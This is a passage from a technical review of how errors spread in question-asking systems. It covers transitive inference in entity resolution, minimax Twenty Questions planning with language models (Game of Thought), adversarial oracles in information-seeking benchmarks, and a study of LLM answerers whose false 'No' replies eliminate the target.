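A false yes to "Is a bat a bird?" implies nothing by itself. The system can reject it only if it already has the other two answers for at least one rule. With a single rule, this happens one time in three. Otherwise the system accepts the error and gets one more fact wrong, whichever of the other two it reaches last. It may infer that bats have feathers or, if it has already been told that they don't, that birds have none. The system therefore has a 2/3 chance of ending up with two wrong facts and otherwise has none,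 so the average is 1.33 wrong facts.

With four rules, an accepted error makes five facts wrong. The system accepts the error 41% of the time, so the average number of wrong facts is 2.03. To keep that average at one, it would have to accept the error only 20% of the time. A simulation of 4,000 random orders gave an average of 2.10, with a standard error of 0.04. For k rules of this kind, the average grows roughly as 0.89√k. Rules with more premises make the average grow faster, because the system needs more correct answers before it can reject the false one.

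### Stars and chains

Transitivity also involves three facts at a time, so the balance for simple implications doesn't apply to entity resolution. If m records all describe one paper and every answer is correct, the system needs m − 1 questions to group them. If each question is drawn as a line between two records, the lines form a tree whose shape depends on the order of the questions.

Let one answer on this tree be a false "different". Removing that line, e, splits the tree into a part with nₑ records and a part with m − nₑ. Within each part the answers are correct, so the records join up. Any later pair with one record in each part already has a path between them that contains exactly one "different". By the second transitivity rule the system concludes that they differ, and it never asks. All pairs across the split end up wrong, and their number is

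nₑ(m − nₑ).

A potential error on a pair outside the tree costs nothing, because the system skips that pair.

Ten records form 45 pairs. If the system first compares one record, the pivot, with each of the others, the tree is a star. Each line connects a single record to the other nine, so an error on any line affects 1 × 9 = 9 pairs. If the tree is a chain, an error affects 9 pairs when it falls on the line at either end and 5 × 5 = 25 when it falls on the middle line.

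| Ten records of one paper | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked if all answers are true | 9 | 9 |
| Total damage over the 45 possible errors | 81 | 165 |
| Average per wrong answer | 1.80 | 3.67 |
| Worst single error | 9 | 25 |

Both orders ask nine questions, so the number of questions doesn't distinguish them. The star has the lowest first-order risk of any order, because every line in a tree cuts off at least one record and each line in the star cuts off only one. The star's amplification stays below 2 however many records there are.

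The difference is larger if an adversary chooses which answer is false. An answerer who can lie once can wait for the middle question of the chain and separate 25 pairs, while a lie about any question in the star separates only 9. With 100 records, the figures are 2,500 and 99. Choosing the pivot at random helps only if the adversary has to pick the false pair in advance. With ten records, the system then asks about that pair one time in five, so the expected damage falls to 1.8 pairs. An adversary who hears each question before replying can lie about one that the system does ask.

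Other orders fall between the star and the chain. A random order of 100 records has an amplification of about 9.7, and Gui and Shen prove that amplification eventually grows with the cube root of the number of records. Wang and colleagues recommend asking about the most similar pairs first, which saves questions by finding matches early. But this order links each record to its near neighbours, which can produce long paths. If similarity places the records along a line, the tree is a chain, with an amplification of 33.7 for 100 records. If the records are spread evenly over a square, the amplification is about 16.5.

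### Several errors at once

These figures describe single errors. To see what happens when errors interact, Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one paper and made each answer false with a fixed probability, with 200 runs for each setting. The table gives the share of pairs that the system wrongly separated:

| Error rate | Pivot first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
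| 5% | 9.4% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 45.8% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 60.4% |

At every error rate the pivot order is better, but it still leaves more pairs wrong than asking all 4,950 questions and keeping the answers would. The first-order formula also becomes unreliable. At a 10% error rate it predicts that a random order will separate about 97% of pairs, roughly twice the simulated share, because it counts a pair once for every error on its path.

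A second error can reduce the number of wrong pairs. Suppose ten records of the same entity form groups of four, two and four along a chain. One false "different" between the first and second groups separates the first four records from the other six, so 4 × 6 = 24 pairs are wrong. If the link between the second and third groups is also false, the path between the outer groups contains two "different" answers, which imply nothing about whether those groups match. The system may therefore ask about a pair from the outer groups, get the answer "same" and join them. Only the middle two records are then separated from the other eight, so 2 × 8 = 16 pairs are wrong.

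### The test on Cora

Real errors may not fall at random. Gui and Shen tested this with Cora, a file of 1,879 citation records for 182 papers. The 23 papers with at least 20 records each gave 1,266 records and 62,423 pairs, and the correct answer for every pair was "same". The answerer was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. It saw six worked examples and then one pair of records at a time, and 6.6% of its answers were wrong. Gui and Shen reused the same saved answers for every order, so any differences in the results come from the order alone.

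| Order | Wrong pairs at the end | Wrong answers among the questions on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar first | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Pivot first | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| Random | 15.3% | 8.6% |

The pivot order beat the random one by 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 18.7. The most-similar-first order, which was expected to do worst, did best, although its lead over the pivot order is within the margin of error. Judging by the last column, the likely reason is that the model seldom failed on nearly identical citations, so this order built its tree mostly from correct answers. It lost its advantage when Gui and Shen scattered each paper's errors at random among its pairs. Its amplification rose from 0.85 to 3.48, while the pivot order's rose only from 1.37 to 1.73.

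A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but each might do more damage. Gui and Shen varied the model's error rate by moving the score at which its answer counted as "same". The random order's amplification was 1.61 at 20% wrong answers and 4.85 at 1.1%, while the pivot order's stayed between 1.20 and 1.48. All of these results come from one model, because the other model they tried answered "different" almost every time, which made every order look the same.

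Wang and colleagues had already seen the effect with human workers on a version of the same data. Pruning cut the work from 1,465 batches of questions to 52 and the time from 755 hours to 32, but the F-measure fell from 79.8% to 74.3%. This measure combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to labels the system deduced from wrong answers.

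### False matches

A false "same" spreads differently, because it joins two distinct things. Suppose two papers have ten records each, and the pivot method puts one record into the wrong group. That record is wrongly grouped with ten records and separated from the nine it belongs with, so 19 pairs are wrong. Gui and Shen prove that a single false match causes errors only among the records of the two papers involved, however many other papers the file contains, because correct answers of "different" keep the rest separate.

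This protection weakens when false matches are common. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". The record matches one branch in Portland and another in Seattle, so a system that follows chains of matches merges the two branches without comparing them. Following these chains raised the F-measure from 0.32 to 0.89 on Cora, but cut it from 0.67 to 0.002 on a file of five million records where about half of the initial matches were wrong. The paper's remedy is to compare several records from each group directly before merging the groups.

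### When errors are neither independent nor final

The damage formulas assume that one error doesn't make the next more likely. That is reasonable if the model sees only two records at a time, but many systems show it all the records they have already linked. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with records of French suppliers in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*. They showed models four records of one company, then replaced one of the four with a record of a different company and asked about another record of that second company. The replacement raised false matches from 31% to 55% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 7.5% to 14.2% for the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. An early mistake thus spreads through the model's later answers as well as through the questions the system skips.

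The first-order formula also holds only when errors are rare, yet *Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd* (2015) puts the error rate of online workers as high as 30%. And the formulas describe only systems that never recheck an answer. The system in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) rechecks each match against evidence from neighbouring records. On a set of film records, this overturned about 12% of the language model's early false matches.

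## Minimax questioning against a truthful answerer who picks the hardest target

If a questioner always starts with the same question, the same targets always take it the longest to find, and a truthful adversary can identify them after watching a few games. In February 2026, Cui and colleagues framed Twenty Questions as a game against such an adversary and used game theory to decide what a language model should ask.

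### The rules of Strategic Language Search

Cui and colleagues call the game Strategic Language Search. One player, the Item Chooser, secretly picks a target from a finite list. The other, the Questioner, asks yes/no questions one at a time and can base each one on the earlier answers. The game ends when only one candidate fits all the answers. The Questioner loses one point for each question asked and the Item Chooser gains one, so the game is zero-sum.

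The Questioner is not allowed to guess early. The game could instead impose a fixed penalty for wrong guesses, but Cui and colleagues preferred the stricter rule because a doctor should rule out every other disease before starting treatment.

Both players know the list, the available questions and the correct answer to every question about every item. Each question has exactly one correct answer for each item, whatever the players have said before. The Item Chooser cannot lie after picking the target, and if a language model supplies the answers, it makes no mistakes. The Item Chooser's only decision is therefore which item to pick.

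Ordinary language doesn't always fit these rules. Cui and colleagues give the example of asking whether a person could pick up the Titanic. The answer is no for the ship but yes for a DVD of the film. Their experiments avoid the problem by treating the language model's answer as correct by definition.

### Three items and a random first question

Their smallest example has three candidates and three questions. "Oppenheimer" can mean the physicist or the film, so it counts as both a person and a movie.

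| Candidate | Related to codes? | Is it a movie? | Is it a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alan Turing | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Beautiful Mind | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer to each question is no for exactly one candidate. If the first answer is no, the game is over. If it is yes, two candidates remain and the Questioner needs one more question.

Suppose the Questioner always begins with codes. Oppenheimer then takes one question and the other two take two, so an opponent who knows the habit picks Turing and the game always lasts two questions. Another fixed opening would only change which candidate is easy. But if the Questioner picks the first question at random, with equal chances, every target has one chance in three of producing an immediate no. The expected number of questions is

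1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3,

whichever target the opponent picks.

The Questioner can't do better than this against a good opponent. If the Item Chooser also picks at random, every opening question has one chance in three of ending the game, so 5/3 is the lowest average the Questioner can achieve. These two random strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game the Questioner's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

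min over x of max over y of u(x, y) = max over y of min over x of u(x, y).

Here x gives the probability that the Questioner chooses each of its possible plans, y gives the probability that the Item Chooser picks each target, and u is the expected number of questions. The number that both sides equal is called the value of the game, which is 5/3 in this example.

The average of 5/3 holds only if the opponent commits to a target before the Questioner draws and cannot predict the draw, though the opponent may know the probabilities. If the software used the same random seed every time, an opponent could learn which question was coming and pick a target that would get a yes. An answerer who never settles on a target can make every game last two questions by saying yes to the opening question, which always leaves two candidates.

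Even then, 5/3 is an average. Two games in three still take two questions, so the longest game is no shorter than with a fixed first question.

Random choice helps here because each question separates one candidate from two. If the Questioner can always divide the candidates in half, every target takes the same number of questions and the Item Chooser has no harder target to pick. Random choice also needs a suitable range of questions. If the Questioner has to start by asking about either codes or movies, the Item Chooser picks *A Beautiful Mind*, which gets a yes to both, and the game takes two questions again.

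### When some targets matter more than others

Recognising a heart attack late does more harm than recognising a cold late. Cui and colleagues therefore define a weighted game, in which the Questioner's penalty is the number of questions multiplied by the target's weight.

Suppose Oppenheimer has a weight of 3 and the other two candidates have a weight of 2 each. If the Questioner still picks its opening with equal chances, Oppenheimer costs 3 × 5/3 = 5 on average and the others cost 10/3, so the opponent picks Oppenheimer. The remedy is to ask about codes more often, because a no to that question identifies Oppenheimer at once. With probabilities of 3/4 for codes and 1/8 for each of the other questions, the expected costs are

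- Oppenheimer: 3 × (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2) = 15/4
- Turing or *A Beautiful Mind*: 2 × (1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 2) = 15/4

The worst case falls from 5 to 3.75, and the opponent again has no reason to prefer one target to another. At equilibrium, the opponent picks Oppenheimer one time in four and each of the others three times in eight. Oppenheimer carries the highest penalty per question, but the Questioner also guards against it most.

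### How Game of Thought chooses a question

Finding the equilibrium with three candidates takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a list of 25 cat and dog breeds, Cui and colleagues needed five to six hours just to build the game tree, because a language model had to propose and answer questions at each of 3,763 decision points. Building the whole tree is impractical with about a hundred candidates, so their system, Game of Thought, looks only a few questions ahead and plans again after every answer.

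1. A language model builds the same kind of tree as in Uncertainty of Thoughts, usually with three candidate questions at each point and three questions deep, at about the same cost in model calls.
2. The program turns the tree into a small game in which the opponent begins by picking one of the remaining candidates. Where a branch stops with several candidates left, the program adds the base-2 logarithm of their number as an estimate of the questions still to come. For example, three questions that leave eight candidates count as 3 + 3 = 6. The estimate is optimistic, since it assumes even splits from that point on.
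3. A standard solver finds an approximate equilibrium by counterfactual regret minimization. The solver plays the small game against itself many times. At each decision point it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each question would have done than the mixture it was using, and it then gives more probability to the questions with the highest regret. The average of all these mixtures approaches an equilibrium.
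4. The program draws one question according to the equilibrium probabilities and asks it. It deletes the candidates that conflict with the answer and returns to the first step. If the tree already reaches the end of the game on every branch, the program keeps its existing plan.

The opponent in the second step may "re-choose" the target at every turn, although the real target never changes. This forces the planner to provide for every remaining candidate. Suppose the planner had instead calculated early on that a good opponent would pick the Siamese cat only one time in a hundred, and used that figure for the rest of the game. It could then leave the Siamese until last with little apparent harm. But an opponent who expected this would pick the Siamese from the start, making the figure wrong.

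Poker programs use the same idea, known as safe subgame search, to ensure that a strategy recalculated in the middle of a game is no worse than the old one, whatever the opponent does. Cui and colleagues prove that Game of Thought is safe in this sense if the estimates at the ends of the branches depend only on which candidates remain, as the logarithm does. In preliminary trials, this version also did better than unsafe ones. However, the proof compares the new plan with an estimate that is usually too low for natural questions, so it does not set a maximum length for a real game.

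### Results with GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5

Cui and colleagues tested the method with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, both well behind the leading models of December 2026. The five candidate lists contained 136 common things, 128 items (mostly animals and dishes), the 25 breeds, 100 diseases and 59 car faults. The main comparison was with Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans for a randomly chosen target. Direct prompting left the choice of each question to the model.

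Every method played against every target on each list, and its score is the number of questions it needed for its hardest target. The second column gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which is roughly the number of questions needed if each one halves the remaining candidates.

| Candidates | log₂ | GPT-4.1: Game of Thought | GPT-4.1: Uncertainty of Thoughts | GPT-4.1: direct prompting | Qwen: Game of Thought | Qwen: Uncertainty of Thoughts | Qwen: direct prompting |
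|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common things | 7.1 | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11 | 12.7 |
| 128 mixed items | 7.0 | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 12 | 19.2 |
| 25 breeds | 4.6 | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 100 diseases | 6.6 | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 59 car faults | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.7 |

In every setting, Game of Thought needed the fewest questions in the worst case, 0.8 to 1.6 fewer than Uncertainty of Thoughts. With GPT-4.1 on the breeds, even direct prompting had a better worst case than Uncertainty of Thoughts, so planning for the average case can increase the number of questions needed for the hardest target.

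Game of Thought chooses at random and its games vary in length, so Cui and colleagues averaged ten games for each target and took the highest average as the score. On the common things, the score of 10.2 means that at least one game took 11 or more questions, which is at least as many as Uncertainty of Thoughts needed for its hardest target. The same is true of GPT-4.1 on the diseases, where an average of 12.2 implies a game of at least 13 questions. The method lowers the expected length for the hardest target, but a clinic that wanted a strict limit on every consultation could not rely on these figures.

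The gains were larger in the weighted game. GPT-5.2 gave each disease and car fault a severity from 1 to 10, and the items in Twenty Questions received random weights. With GPT-4.1, the worst weighted cost for the diseases fell from 110.0 to 78.3. A cost of 110 corresponds to 11 questions for a disease of severity 10. Cui and colleagues report an improvement of 15% to 40% over Uncertainty of Thoughts, although the costs they list for individual settings give a range of 16% to 34%. Part of the advantage arises because Uncertainty of Thoughts chooses questions by information gain and ignores the weights, so it may use its early questions to separate minor complaints.

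### How much depends on the questions

The solver can only choose among the questions that the language model proposes, so its equilibrium strategy can be poor if a good question is missing. Cui and colleagues tested this on the breeds by giving one breed a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1. The best first question is whether the target is the heavily weighted breed. When they added that question to the opening choices by hand, Game of Thought consistently found the best strategy. When they left it out, the results were much worse.

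When the prompt demanded even splits, GPT-4.1 asked about spelling, such as whether a breed's name began with a letter from A to M. These questions divide a list neatly, and the worst case dropped from 7.4 to 6.4 for the breeds and from 11.8 to 9.2 for the 128 mixed items. But a patient can't answer questions about the spelling of an undiagnosed disease, so the main results come from a prompt that forbids such questions.

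Cui and colleagues ran a simulation without a language model, in which they controlled how evenly each question divided the 136 common things. When every question split the candidates at random 40 to 60, Game of Thought needed 8.8 questions in the worst case and Uncertainty of Thoughts needed 10. With a 25 to 75 split, they needed 11.6 and 15. Game theory therefore helps most when good questions are scarce, although the pattern was less clear with real questions.

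Looking only three questions ahead also makes the search longer. For the 25 breeds, Cui and colleagues solved the complete game with GPT-4.1's natural questions, and the worst case fell from 7.4 questions to 5.64. With the same complete tree, Uncertainty of Thoughts improved only from 9 to 8. If the Questioner could ask about any set of breeds, the value of the game would be about 4.7. The short lookahead therefore seems to lengthen the search more than the wording of the questions does, though the complete game also excluded questions that didn't separate any candidates, which may explain some of the difference.

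### The case for planning for the average

In medical diagnosis, for example, nobody chooses the disease to prolong the consultation. If the target doesn't depend on the questioner's strategy and the frequency of each target is known, it makes sense to minimise the average number of questions, and guarding against an adversary wastes questions. Suppose that in the three-item game Oppenheimer is the target 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Opening with codes takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 questions on average. The equilibrium strategy takes 5/3 whatever the frequencies are, so the Questioner asks almost half a question more per game to lower the worst case from 2 to 5/3.

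The sacrifice was smaller with real questions. Cui and colleagues drew 50 sets of disease frequencies based on the number of cases in their data and used them to calculate average lengths for Qwen's games. Game of Thought and Uncertainty of Thoughts had similar averages. Both did better than direct prompting, but a planner that knew the frequencies did clearly better still. Uncertainty of Thoughts assumes all diseases are equally likely, so it poorly represents average-case planning when the frequencies are available.

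The frequencies may also be wrong. In a further test, Cui and colleagues concentrated the probability around whichever disease took a given method longest to identify. Uncertainty of Thoughts had a much worse average than Game of Thought when the probabilities were chosen to hurt it, and the two were about level when they were chosen to hurt Game of Thought. Cicalese, Laber and Saettler (2013), in *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation*, also consider the worst case because the probabilities are often only rough estimates and a slow diagnosis can kill. Their efficient method keeps both the average and the worst case within a factor of the best possible, and that factor grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. No efficient method can guarantee a slower-growing factor unless P = NP.

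A questioner can balance average cost against worst-case cost. *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems* (Saettler, Laber and Cicalese, 2014) combines a plan that has a low average cost with one that has a low worst-case cost, W. The questioner follows the average-case plan until its next question would bring the total cost to ρW or more, where ρ is a number chosen in advance, and then switches to the worst-case plan for the remaining candidates.

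A search costs less than ρW before the switch and at most W after it, so its total cost is at most (1 + ρ)W. Any target that triggers the switch would have cost at least ρW under the original plan, so adding at most W multiplies its cost by at most 1 + 1/ρ. The average cost is therefore at most (1 + 1/ρ)E.

Suppose there are 128 candidates, and the most likely has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. Asking about them one by one takes about 2 questions on average but 127 in the worst case. Splitting the candidates evenly each time always takes 7. With ρ = 1, the questioner asks about the six likeliest candidates and, if none is the target, splits the other 122 in at most 7 questions. The average rises only to 2.08, while the worst case falls to 13. Unlike the scores for Game of Thought, this limit of 13 applies to every game, because nothing in the plan is random. It also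 holds if the answerer knows the plan and delays choosing a target, provided the answers remain true of at least one candidate.

### An answerer who discloses as little as possible

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026) includes an opponent that keeps some choices open during the conversation. In its logic problems, a model receives rules about a person called Alice, a few facts and a final question, such as whether Alice is smart. It can ask for one more fact per turn, for up to ten turns, and decides when to stop. The difficulty, k, is the smallest number of missing facts guaranteed to settle the final question. The main measure is final sufficiency, the share of conversations in which the model obtains enough facts to settle the question, whether or not it answers correctly.

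The answer to the final question is fixed from the start, but several combinations of facts may be consistent with it. Suppose Alice is smart exactly when she is both plain and proud, and that the hidden answer is that she isn't smart. The model asks whether she is plain. The benchmark's answering programs, called oracles, reply according to different rules:

- The cooperative oracle gives the value that reduces the uncertainty most. It says that Alice is not plain, which settles the question.
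- The adversarial oracle gives the value that leaves as many outcomes open as possible. It says that she is plain, so the model also has to ask whether she is proud.
- The random oracle picks a value that fits the rules, and it may say "not sure" if they leave the matter open.

All these replies are truthful in that they are consistent with the rules and the hidden answer. But the adversarial oracle has more freedom than the Item Chooser, who has to decide everything before the first question.

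The adversarial oracle is not always harder to deal with than the random oracle. It has to give a definite value, so each new question brings at least one fact, while the random oracle can reply "not sure", which uses up a turn and may bring none. In the example, the model can settle the question on the second turn whatever the adversarial oracle replies, but a "not sure" from the random oracle can prevent this. The adversarial oracle also looks only one step ahead. A reply that leaves the most outcomes open now may make the next question more revealing, so its policy is not a minimax strategy for the whole conversation.

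The main results for the logic problems come from conversations with the adversarial oracle. All the models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

| Model | Final sufficiency, one missing fact | Final sufficiency, three missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 27.5% |

The adversary does not cause most of the decline. The researchers also tested four models on gene-network problems with the other oracles. As the number of missing facts rose from one to four, final sufficiency fell by 30 to 42 percentage points with the random oracle and by 25 to 39 points with the cooperative one. The cooperative oracle made the problems easier overall, but models still failed often with it.

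A common reason was that they stopped asking too soon. In one experiment with three missing facts, the program rejected any final answer given before the third question. Final sufficiency for Qwen3-30B rose from 27.5% to 53.2%, while GPT-5-mini, which seldom stopped early, showed no significant change. This failure can't occur in Strategic Language Search, because the game continues until one candidate remains. A model that stops asking too early would gain little from a better strategy for choosing questions.

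### What the guarantee covers, and what one false answer does to it

An exact equilibrium strategy guarantees that the expected number of questions will not exceed the value of the game, whichever target the opponent picks. This requires that the target is on the list, the questioner knows the correct answer to each available question for every candidate, the opponent chooses before the random draws, and every answer is true. Game of Thought only approximates such an equilibrium, because it looks a few questions ahead and uses an optimistic estimate for the rest. Its practical advantage is therefore an experimental result, and the theorem does not guarantee that a diagnosis will take at most 12.2 questions.

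The guarantee covers only the length of the search. If every answer is true, the last remaining candidate must be the target. But the method permanently eliminates every candidate that conflicts with an answer, so a single false answer removes the target.

A lie can even shorten the search. If the target is Turing and the answerer falsely denies any connection with codes, the Questioner names Oppenheimer after one question. This wrong guess gets the best possible score under the rules of Strategic Language Search.

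Shorter searches give an unreliable answerer fewer chances to make a mistake, but the effect is small. If each answer is independently wrong 5% of the time, an 11-question search has a 57% chance of getting only correct answers. Reducing the length to 10.2 questions raises this only to about 59%.

The opponent's ability to re-choose the target does not protect against lies either. At every turn the planner considers the worst remaining candidate, so it no longer considers a target that a false answer has eliminated. Berlekamp's rule can allow for a limited number of lies because it keeps candidates that conflict with a few of the replies.

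## Errors that arise when one language model answers another

Experiments on questioning often use a second language model as the answerer. Even without instructions to lie, this model may answer wrongly because it misreads a description or understands a question differently from the questioner. Hard elimination then removes the target permanently. The damage depends on how often this happens and how many spare questions the game allows.

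### A game without spare questions

In September 2026, Potash tested models with a game in which the questioner must find one paragraph among N using exactly log₂ N questions, which leaves no room for error. The paragraphs are the openings of Wikipedia articles, and N ranges from 4 to 1,024, so the questioner has between two and ten questions. On each turn it sees every paragraph and all the earlier questions and answers, but no list of the remaining candidates, so it has to work out again which ones are left. The answerer sees only the target's title and text and the current question, and replies with one word. The same model plays both parts in separate conversations.

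Six models played 68 games each, or 408 in total, with the same targets.

| Model | Games won | Win rate | Wins with 1,024 paragraphs (of 8) | Agreement per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 82% | 4 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 81% | 6 | 0.988 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 75% | 5 | 0.994 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 72% | 5 | 0.967 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 66% | 2 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 41% | 1 | 0.900 |

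The last column estimates the probability that the answerer's reply agrees with an independent judge. Potash calculated it from the number of games with at least one wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in about 33 of its 68 games, so the share without an error was about 0.52. The games averaged 6.24 questions, and 0.900 to the power of 6.24 is 0.52, so the estimate for Claude Opus 5 is 0.900.

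The first five models are too close to rank, but Claude Opus 5 is clearly behind them. It placed at or near the top of general leaderboards, so its result here is weak evidence of its overall ability. Anthropic also offers stronger models, which Potash did not test.

### Three ways to lose

To find out why models lost, Potash had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 judge the correct answer to each question, both for the target and for the paragraph that the questioner finally named. Each loss then falls into one of three groups:

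- In an answer error, the answerer replied wrongly about the target and so ruled it out.
- In a discrimination failure, every answer was right, but the named paragraph fits them all as well. The questions never separated it from the target.
- In a prediction error, every answer was right, but the questioner named a paragraph that conflicts with them.

Answer errors account for 47–55% of the losses, discrimination failures (poor questions) for 42–49% and prediction errors for 2–4%, depending on the judge. No single model's losses follow this split closely. Claude Opus 5 lost 40 games, 32 of them through answer errors. The other five models, which played better, lost 84 games between them, 52 through discrimination failures and 30 through answer errors.

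Questions that split the candidates slightly unevenly are enough to cause a discrimination failure. In one game with 16 paragraphs, Claude Opus 5 received four correct answers, which cut the candidates to nine, five, three and then two. It had no questions left, guessed between the two and lost.

The judges gave the same verdict on about 98% of questions, though models of the same generation may make the same mistakes. The judges also found fewer errors in their own answers than other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol found answer errors in seven of its own games, while the other two judges found them in 15 and 11. Potash therefore ignored each model's verdicts on itself when estimating agreement. Because the judges disagree on about 2% of questions, differences between agreement rates above roughly 0.98 mean little.

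### One false "No"

An answer error occurred in a game with 32 paragraphs, in which the target was a paragraph about Vocento, a Spanish media group. Claude Opus 5 both asked and answered the questions. Potash checked by hand how each question divided the remaining paragraphs.

| Question: is the subject ... | Split | Answer given | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| associated with the United States? | 16 and 16 | No | No |
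| associated with a country in Europe? | 8 and 8 | No | Yes |
| associated with Asia or Oceania? | 4 and 3 | No | No |
| a species? | 2 and 2 | No | No |
| an individual human? | 1 and 1 | No | No |

The questioner split the candidates almost in half each time and named *Sea Shepherd II*, the only paragraph that fit all five answers. The second answer had already eliminated Vocento, so the last three questions could not help.

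This game is weak evidence of the model's reliability, because it comes from a pilot with a faulty instruction. Potash had told the answerer to rely on the document alone. The paragraph describes Vocento as Spanish but does not mention that Spain is in Europe, so the instruction required the answer "No". Before the main games, Potash changed the instruction to allow ordinary world knowledge and used Spain and Europe as the example. Even so, in a later game Claude Opus 5 answered "No" when asked whether Vocento was Spanish.

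The questioner could not have noticed the mistake. As with the eight birds and fruits, each question halved the candidates exactly, so every possible sequence of answers matched a candidate and none could indicate an error. Five noes was the sequence for *Sea Shepherd II*, and at the start of the game it was as likely as any other. A "No" to a sixth question, such as whether the subject is a ship, would have shown that an answer was false, but not which one.

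A run of no answers can be a weak sign of an earlier false answer. Once a false answer has eliminated the target, the questioner chooses questions to divide the remaining paragraphs, and the target may have none of the properties they ask about. In the games with an answer error, the share of yes answers fell from 35% before the error to 23% afterwards. But the share rose for two of the six models, and a questioner with no spare questions cannot investigate a suspicious run of noes.

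Some false answers do no harm. Each judge found between five and nine games that the questioner won despite an answer error. The questioner may have made the same mistake about the target as the answerer, or the judge may have been wrong. The search depends on whether the questioner and the answerer classify the target in the same way. Potash's judges tested something slightly different, whether the answers were correct.

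### A bias towards "No"

In the main games, all three judges marked 34 of Claude Opus 5's answers as wrong, and 32 of these were "No". Most concerned facts stated in the target's first sentence. The model denied that the actress Daniella Alonso was a woman and that the Chinese singer Liu Yuning was a musician or singer. In seven games it denied that a person was "an individual human being". It had been instructed not to fall back on "No" when uncertain.

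Potash has no explanation for this bias. Excessive caution about going beyond the text would not explain answers that contradict it. Potash had also developed the instructions by watching Claude Opus 5 play, which should have helped that model, if anything. The other models may share the bias to a lesser degree, since all six answered "Yes" to fewer than half of the opening questions, but narrow questions would also produce few "Yes" answers.

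The errors are therefore asymmetrical, so a "Yes" from this answerer is stronger evidence than a "No". They are also not random, so asking a question again could easily bring the same false denial.

The wording of a question can also lead to a false "No". In the pilot, the questioner asked whether a subject was "primarily associated with Spain rather than Italy" because another candidate was Italian. The answerer, which had seen only the paragraph about a Spanish company, answered "No". Potash told questioners to avoid such contrasts, and none appeared in a sample of 12 later questions.

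Software can also introduce errors. In the first set of games with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model's reasoning often used up the space for its reply, and the program treated fragments of the reasoning as questions and guesses. Gemini lost all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs. After Potash lowered the model's reasoning setting and repeated the games, Gemini won six of the eight.

### Do the errors compound as the formula predicts?

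If each round succeeds independently with probability p, the questioner wins with probability p^(log₂ N), where N is the number of paragraphs. Potash reports that this formula, with p = 0.928, fits the combined results of the five leading models. However, for 1,024 paragraphs the formula gives 0.928¹⁰, or 47%, while the fitted figure is 56%.

The difference arises because Potash fitted a straight line with an intercept to the logarithm of the win rate. The fitted curve is actually about 1.17 × 0.928^(log₂ N), which has two parameters and gives an impossible win rate of 101% for four paragraphs. Fitting the same win counts without the factor of 1.17 gives p ≈ 0.954.

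| Paragraphs | Games won | Potash's fitted curve | 0.928^(log₂ N) | 0.954^(log₂ N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 101% | 86% | 91% |
| 16 | 90% | 87% | 74% | 83% |
| 64 | 75% | 75% | 64% | 75% |
| 256 | 62% | 65% | 55% | 69% |
| 1,024 | 55% | 56% | 47% | 62% |

The values in the last column differ from some results by several points, but with at most 40 games at each size, chance could explain gaps that large. A constant failure rate is therefore still plausible, at about 4.6% per round instead of 7.2%. The lower rate also agrees better with Potash's other estimates. The five models' answers agreed with the judges about 98.1% of the time, and their questions separated the target from its competitors in about 97.4% of rounds. Multiplying these gives 0.956, or a failure rate of about 4.4% per round. All these figures come from the same games, so their agreement shows that they are consistent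 but does not independently confirm the formula.

The paper contradicts itself on whether Potash tested the assumption that errors are independent. The abstract says that Potash did, and found that the failure rate did not change significantly from round to round (χ² = 10.5 with 9 degrees of freedom, p = 0.31) and that a failure in one round did not make a failure in the next more likely. But the results section states, "We do not test the independence assumption."

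Even a steady failure rate would not prove that errors are independent. If some paragraphs are much harder to answer questions about than others, errors will cluster in those games even though the average rate is the same in every round. More games would then be free of errors than the formula predicts. Potash also used only one set of paragraphs for each size, so the effect of a difficult set could be mistaken for an effect of size.

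### Misclassified items and restarts

Cui and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to reproduce the results of Uncertainty of Thoughts. In that method, a separate copy of the model answers for the target. If its answer conflicts with how the planner has sorted the target, the planner deletes the target and may have to restart the game. Cui and colleagues report that these restarts were frequent and drastically affected the worst case, but they do not give a rate.

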